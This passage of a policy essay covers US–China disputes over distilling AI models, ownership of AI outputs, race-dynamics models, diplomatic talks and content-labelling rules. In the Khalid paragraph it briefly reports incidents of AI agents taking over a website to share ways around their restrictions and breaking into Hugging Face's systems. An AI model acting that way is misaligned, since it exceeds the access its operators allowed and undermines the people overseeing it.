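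An American provider therefore could not sell a Chinese developer the medical conversations of 50,000 Americans. But neither country's data rules would stop the same developer from inventing 50,000 medical questions, putting them to the provider's model and keeping the answers. The rules protect the people in the conversations but do little to protect the company whose model produced the answers.

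### The charge of double standards

American laboratories have trained on other people's books, pictures and articles, and many of the owners are suing them. When Anthropic published its accusations, Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". China's Commerce Ministry makes a similar complaint about Washington.

The laboratories' best reply concerns how the Chinese companies got the answers. A developer that copies a public web page takes what the owner showed to everyone, whereas the Hangzhou company lied about its identity to buy something the provider had refused to sell it. Anthropic's statement likewise accepts distillation as legitimate and objects to fraudulent accounts and broken terms. Just Security adds that authors can sue American laboratories in American courts, while a laboratory has little hope of a remedy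 against a company in China.

The laboratories' own record weakens this reply. Just Security concedes that the laboratories may often have broken websites' terms of service when they collected training data. Anthropic and Meta also downloaded books from pirate sites, in copies that no author had offered to the public. Authors could at least sue, and Anthropic paid them, but only after it had trained its models.

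The laboratories could also argue that a student model competes directly with its teacher, whereas a chatbot does not replace any particular novel. The ruling against Ross Intelligence supports this argument, because Ross was building a direct rival to Westlaw. But Westlaw had a copyright to enforce because people had written its headnotes. Writers and illustrators would reply that AI outputs do replace their work when there are enough of these outputs, an argument that the US Justice Department has asked a court to reject.

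A consistent rule would let anyone train on material they obtained without deception or piracy. It would prohibit both the false accounts and the pirated books, but it would let a Chinese developer train on any AI answers that users had posted online. The laboratories can defend that rule without contradicting themselves. They would have more trouble defending a right to stop competitors from learning from their outputs no matter how the competitors obtained them.

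### Who would hold a right in the answers

If Congress extended copyright to AI outputs, the right would go to the customer under American providers' current terms. Here the customer is the Hangzhou company, so it would own the answers it is accused of stealing.

The right could help providers only if they kept it. The company with the packaging picture would then need its AI supplier's cooperation to stop a competitor from copying the picture. It might also need permission to train a small in-house model on its own AI-written reports. Customers would object, and a provider that offered better terms could win them over.

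Congress could instead split the right, so that the customer owned the output and the provider could stop others from training on it. The provider's right would be sui generis, and broader than the protection in the 1984 chip law, because it would forbid competitors from studying the output through distillation, while the chip law let them copy a layout to study it.

Neither version would do much in China, where the training takes place. A Chinese court would apply Chinese copyright law and look for human creative input, and the provider supplied none. If China adopts the fair-use system for training that its copyright regulator has proposed, using even a protected output this way might be legal. National treatment would not make a new American right enforceable in China unless the Chinese legislature created a similar right.

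The provider could sue in the United States if the student model went on sale there. Proof would be difficult because many models give similar answers, partly because they learned from the same web pages, which now contain a good deal of AI text. The US International Trade Commission can block infringing imports, but the Federal Circuit ruled in 2015 that this power covers physical goods and not digital files, so it does not extend to downloaded models.

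### Open-weight models going the other way

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can generate as many answers as they like on any suitable computer of their own, and the developer cannot cut off their access. Their questions also stay with them, whereas an American who types into a Chinese company's chatbot may be sending the conversation to China.

Much of this traffic now runs from China to the United States. Chinese models were used more than American ones for 19 straight weeks up to early September 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, according to figures cited by Chen and Li. These figures overstate China's share of the market because many large companies buy directly from American providers. Even so, nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

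A right against distillation could make these start-ups liable. Suppose an American model's answers helped to train a Chinese open-weight model, and a start-up in Texas used the Chinese model's answers to train a customer-service system. If the American provider's right extended to models trained indirectly on its answers, the start-up could infringe without dealing with the provider. If the law gave foreigners the same right, the Chinese developer could sue the start-up too. A new right might also tempt Chinese developers to drop generous terms like DeepSeek's.

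Congress is considering a similar idea for military purchases. Zhou reports that a clause in the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies. The ban would also cover "derivative models", including those substantially derived from the banned ones by distillation. A contractor would have to find out what its suppliers had trained their models on, and many suppliers may not know. The bill had not become law by mid-October.

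China's highest court has leaned towards protecting people who release software for free. According to An Ranran, its September 2026 Opinions let judges excuse a developer whose code modules for AI are used by someone else to infringe, if the developer gave the modules away and disclosed their functions and risks. The passage mentions code, so it is unclear whether it covers a model's parameters. It also deals with what later users do, and may not excuse how the developer obtained its own training data.

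Just Security describes the free release of distilled models as a subsidy to the world market at American developers' expense. Some of that subsidy goes to American start-ups, which get a capable model for the cost of running it. If the American government stopped these releases, it would help its largest AI companies but raise costs for many smaller ones.

Washington could also support American alternatives. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Nvidia has put about $800 million into Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. If such models become good enough, American companies will need Chinese ones less. But Chinese developers will also be able to download and distil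 them without opening an account.

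## Effects on the race and on cooperation over safety

A developer that can train on the outputs of a rival's model loses less by coming second. Economic theory suggests that this should make the race between them less intense, while American officials and laboratories think it makes the race more dangerous. Both could be right, because copying also brings the trailing developer closer to the leader.

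### What makes rivals race harder

Suppose two developers compete to build the leading model, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. A developer that spends $30 million against a rival's $10 million has a 75 percent chance. The winner gets a prize W and the loser a smaller prize L. When both spend x, one more dollar raises a developer's chance of winning by 1/(4x). Winning is worth W − L more than losing, so the extra dollar pays for itself as long as (W − L)/(4x) is above 1. Both sides therefore stop at

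x = (W − L)/4

If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, each side spends 25. If copying changes the prizes to 60 and 40, each spends 5. The prizes still add up to 100 and each side still has an even chance, but together they spend 10 on the race instead of 50.

Patent-race models cover the case in which the winner's patent leaves the loser with nothing. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm commits its research spending at the start, and it commits less when it has more rivals. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde instead assumed that firms pay for research only until one of them succeeds, and found that each firm spends more when it has more rivals. In both models, firms spend more than is best for society because no firm takes into account the losses its success causes the others.

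Neither model includes accidents. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added them in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so victory goes to the team with the highest ability minus precaution. The model uses a number called enmity, e, for how much a team minds losing. At e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it is as good as winning. If two teams don't know how able either of them is, each chooses precautions of

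μ/(2e)

up to the maximum of 1, where μ is the most by which their abilities can differ.

With prizes of 60 and 40, second place is worth two-thirds as much as first, so e is 1/3. The table gives the chance of avoiding disaster.

| | Second place worth nothing (e = 1) | Second place worth two-thirds of first (e = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities can differ a lot (μ = 0.5) | 25% | 75% |
| Abilities are nearly equal (μ = 0.1) | 5% | 15% |

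Copying moves the two teams to the right in this table, because the loser gets more, and down, because the follower catches up. Starting from 25 percent, they could end up at 75 or 15 percent. In this model, copying makes the race safer only if it shrinks the difference in prizes by a larger proportion than the difference in ability. The model is very simple, and nobody knows where the real laboratories would sit in the table.

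*To regulate or not* (2019) models competition among many developers, where being careful adds costs and slows a developer down. In the model, only the careless developer bears the risk. A serious AI accident would probably hurt many other people too, so each developer has less reason to be careful than the model assumes.

### How much ownership adds to the prize

Giving customers ownership of what they make would hardly change the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes for companies that sell access to models. In the earlier example, ownership raised a company's sales by 2 percent. If that raises the winner's prize from 100 to 102 while the loser still gets nothing, each side's spending rises from 25 to 25.5. If copying has already brought the prizes to 60 and 40, and both rise by 2 percent, each side's spending rises from 5 to 5.1.

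A right to stop rivals from training on a model's answers could have a much larger effect. If it worked perfectly, it would move the prizes from 60 and 40 back towards 100 and 0, and raise spending from 5 back towards 25. But an American right would have little force in China, where the training takes place. Trade blacklists and technical defences are more likely to widen the gap between the prizes, and neither requires anyone to own the answers.

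Governments, however, care about which country leads in AI. "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win," Trump said of AI in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Lawder reported for Reuters in May that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China. Copyright adds almost nothing to this kind of lead. For example, a navy that uses AI to write submarine-tracking software will keep it secret, and no foreign court could stop a rival navy from using a stolen copy.

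Chinese officials may see the goal of the race differently. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that the real winners would be the companies that install AI in factories, rather than those that build the models. If China's planners agree, having the second-best model would hurt them less than Washington supposes. Restrictions that push Chinese companies to build everything themselves could change that.

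Ownership rules could still intensify the race if each government felt it had to match the other's. Since the Beijing ruling in Li v. Liu, however, neither government has changed its rules for pictures and text in response to the other.

Some scholars doubt that either country gains by racing, whatever the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing no matter what the other does. It argues that racing makes the other side more likely to race and raises risks for both, so a self-interested government should hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

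### Why easy copying could make a leader hurry or hide

One argument against copying is that it leaves the leading laboratory less time for testing. A laboratory twelve months ahead of a rival can spend three extra months testing a model and still release it first. If the rival uses the answers of the laboratory's model to get within two months, the same extra testing would let the rival release first. American officials tend to reason similarly about national leads. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

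This argument depends on the rival also building models of its own. A company that only copies can't begin until the leader releases a model, so three more months of testing also delay the copier by three months. Copying makes rushing more likely only when it gives a capable rival a better starting point for its next model.

Leading developers that fear copying have a stronger reason to hide their work, and some have done so. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. Anthropic's newer defences against distillation also limit how much reasoning outsiders can extract. Such measures also reduce access for outside safety researchers who want to check a model's reasoning for signs of deception.

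A leader could also use its best model only inside the company. Outsiders then couldn't find its faults, although criminals without access couldn't use it either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more broadly that racing encourages secrecy and so makes public debate about the risks harder. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know one another's abilities can take greater risks than teams that have to guess, so secrecy can also reduce risk-taking.

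### Whether unowned results stay unpublished

The best evidence that a lack of intellectual property rights leads to secrecy comes from the nineteenth century. The economist Petra Moser studied nearly 15,000 inventions shown at the world's fairs of 1851 and 1876. Inventors from countries without patent laws concentrated on fields where secrecy protected inventions well from copying, such as scientific instruments and food processing.

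An AI company could reason in the same way. Suppose its system, working alone, finds a cheaper method of training models to follow instructions reliably. The method would make other companies' models safer but would also improve their products. Because no human invented the method, the company cannot patent it, so it can either publish the method and help its rivals or keep it secret. A patent might have let the company publish the method and charge for licences.

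The rule on inventors probably decides few such cases. Both countries already restrict patents on abstract methods, and outsiders cannot easily tell which training method a company used, so a patent would be hard to enforce. Companies also publish results they cannot own. Anthropic released its 3-SAT algorithm, probably because it valued the publicity and scientific credit more than secrecy.

Many safety findings are even less likely to depend on ownership. A test that catches a model lying earns its developer little money, and the developer may want other companies to adopt it. When companies do withhold safety findings, they may be worried about embarrassment, lawsuits or helping criminals. Nobody seems to have counted withheld findings or asked companies whether they withheld them because they lacked ownership rights, so the link between ownership and secrecy about safety remains a guess.

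Fear of copying could make it harder for each country to test the other's models. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to check an American model for dangerous abilities might ask it 100,000 difficult questions and save the answers. To the provider, this would look much like distillation, which Anthropic accused DeepSeek of carrying out through about 150,000 exchanges. Testers could agree to delete the answers or do the work on the provider's premises, but the provider would have to trust them.

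American providers have already refused access for reasons other than distillation. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic was worried about hacking, so an end to distillation would not by itself have led it to grant access.

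### Copied outputs in the talks between Washington and Beijing

Disputes about copying outputs for distillation have entered US–China diplomacy on AI, but neither government seems to have raised the question of whether a person can own a picture made by prompting.

In May 2026, three weeks after the White House issued its memorandum on distillation, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to begin government talks on AI. When a television interviewer asked Bessent about the talks in July, he brought up intellectual property and said that American officials were finding watermarks from US language models in many Chinese ones, according to The Standard's *US China to hold AI talks in September sources say*. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, also mentioned intellectual property and a "level playing field". Within a week China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism"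 and threatened countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Washington wanted to raise distillation and AI-directed cyberattacks in the safety talks. The American side had also suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information. Analysts told Reuters that Beijing wanted to discuss Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models.

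The dispute reached its worst point in early September, when the US security agencies published their accusations against six Chinese companies less than two weeks before the two delegations met for talks. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations but said in the same statement that it was still willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

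The talks went ahead in New York on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) says they were part of the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, which gave American officials an obvious place to raise a commercial complaint. Later that week the two presidents agreed to set up a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements, which differ little except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, instead of "AI". Both quoted passages cover risks, benefits and incidents but don't mention copying.

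Before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said both presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department had again moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips.

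The dispute over copied outputs therefore didn't stop the two governments from agreeing on modest steps, though it may have made those steps smaller. Officials spent time on it that they could have spent on testing, and it gave each side a reason to suspect that the other's safety proposals were commercially motivated. Nobody outside the talks can say how much difference this made, and the two countries had many other reasons for distrust, including chips, Taiwan and tariffs.

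Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, objects to making distillation the subject of the talks. He points to two incidents in 2026 involving agents built on OpenAI's models. In one, the agents took over a defunct German website and used it to share ways of getting around their restrictions. In the other, nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. No Chinese company or model was involved in either incident, so ending distillation entirely would not have prevented them.

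### Labels that trace what AI made

Both countries already have rules for marking AI outputs, which could be a better basis for cooperation than ownership rules. China's labelling measures, in effect since September 2025, require visible labels on AI content that might mislead people and hidden labels in file metadata. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later postponed its start to August 2026. The act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. The United States has no general federal law of this kind.

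| | China's labelling measures | California's AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Images, audio and video |
| Visible label | Required if the content might mislead people | The provider must offer it as an option |
| Hidden label | Provider's name or code and a content number | Provider's name, system and version, time, and a unique identifier |
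| Checking | Platforms must look for hidden labels and warn users | Providers must offer a free detection tool |

The hidden labels required by the two laws both identify the provider and give the item a number, so engineers could agree on a shared format without much change to either law. Platforms in each country could then recognise pictures made by generators in the other. If a faked video of a clash at sea spread during a crisis, officials could use the new incident channel to ask the company named in the label who had made the video.

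Anyone who wants to deceive people will remove a shared label, often just by taking a screenshot, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers may never add one. Shared labels would help mostly with honest and careless users, which is still useful when a misleading video spreads because nobody realised AI had made it.

Other disclosure rules reveal less about where content came from and more about the person's role. The US Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material, and China's top court now requires people who use AI to write court documents to say so, according to the People's Court Daily. A generation record also shows which choices the person made. A shared identifier could link that record to a particular file, which would help a claimant in China if the judge doubts her account of how she made a picture. But providers delete old logs, and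 users may not want them to keep every prompt.

Watermarks can also help a company detect when others have trained models on its outputs, which complicates cooperation. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on another model's watermarked text picks up traces of the pattern. In one test, they could detect these traces when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. Bessent did not explain which watermarks he meant in July, but Chinese developers could reasonably suspect that an American proposal for common text watermarks was partly meant to gather evidence against them. An agreement that began with pictures and video would raise less suspicion, because the distillation dispute is mainly about text.

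Jernite and colleagues note that the American government relies on voluntary commitments and on lawsuits after harm occurs, while China tends to set rules in advance. A voluntary technical standard, which China could make compulsory at home, would therefore probably suit both governments better than a treaty.

### Prospects for common rules on outputs

The two governments' stated positions leave some room for a small agreement and very little for a large one.

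| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| International AI rules | Trump opposes global rules that could constrain AI | Xi wants the two countries to coordinate on security risks |
| Owning AI outputs | Only for human expression; the Copyright Office wants other countries to agree | Officials are to explore rules; the top court has left copyright open |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Unacceptable on a large scale, with sanctions possible | Normal practice, with countermeasures if Washington acts |
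| Open-weight models | Wants the talks to cover open and closed models | Wants to know whether Washington will restrict Chinese ones |

In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi repeated their positions on international rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent commented on open and closed models in a statement to Axios, in which he also said he wanted to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems" (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

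The World Intellectual Property Organization is the obvious place for a worldwide rule. It has held meetings on AI since 2019, but these are for discussion, not for negotiating a text. Its members usually proceed by consensus, which takes time. Their 2024 treaty on patents and genetic resources took more than two decades. The definitions in a treaty on AI outputs could be badly out of date by the time it was adopted.

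Washington and Beijing could move faster on their own. The easiest text would state that only a person can be an author or inventor, which is already the law in both countries. There is a precedent in 2024, when Biden and Xi both affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's, and that officials negotiated only when and how to announce the affirmation.

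Such a statement would give officials some practice at agreeing, but it would settle little. It would leave out the one case on which the two countries disagree, a picture that a person makes with many prompts. If the United States asked China to adopt its rule on prompts, it would be asking China to resolve a question on which Chinese judges disagree. The statement also wouldn't cover distillation, and American negotiators would find it hard to go home and present an agreement on AI and intellectual property that left distillation out.

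Including distillation would make the agreement much harder to reach. MacCarthy and Schonander think it is too early to negotiate "red lines" on subjects such as model theft, because the two sides have not yet rebuilt a minimum of trust. They want technical experts to compare ways of testing models for a short list of dangers, with trade disputes kept separate. They note that a 2024 meeting in Geneva drifted into politics and trade after China sent diplomats to meet American technical experts. On this view, intellectual property would distract from the safety talks, even if trade officials could usefully discuss it elsewhere.

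There is a case for linking the two subjects, because American companies may be more willing to let Chinese researchers test their models if Beijing acts against fraudulent accounts. Chinese officials had already said in Chengdu that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft. A narrow promise to investigate fraudulent accounts would let both governments keep their views of distillation. It would also protect companies in both countries, since China says that Americans have distilled its models too.

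A new shared right in AI outputs is the least likely result. One government could offer it to the other's citizens on condition of equal treatment, as Congress did with chip layouts, but no major AI company seems to want it enough to get either government to try. Both governments also signed the Carolina Principles in September, a G20 agreement that discourages AI-specific rules. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still to settle.
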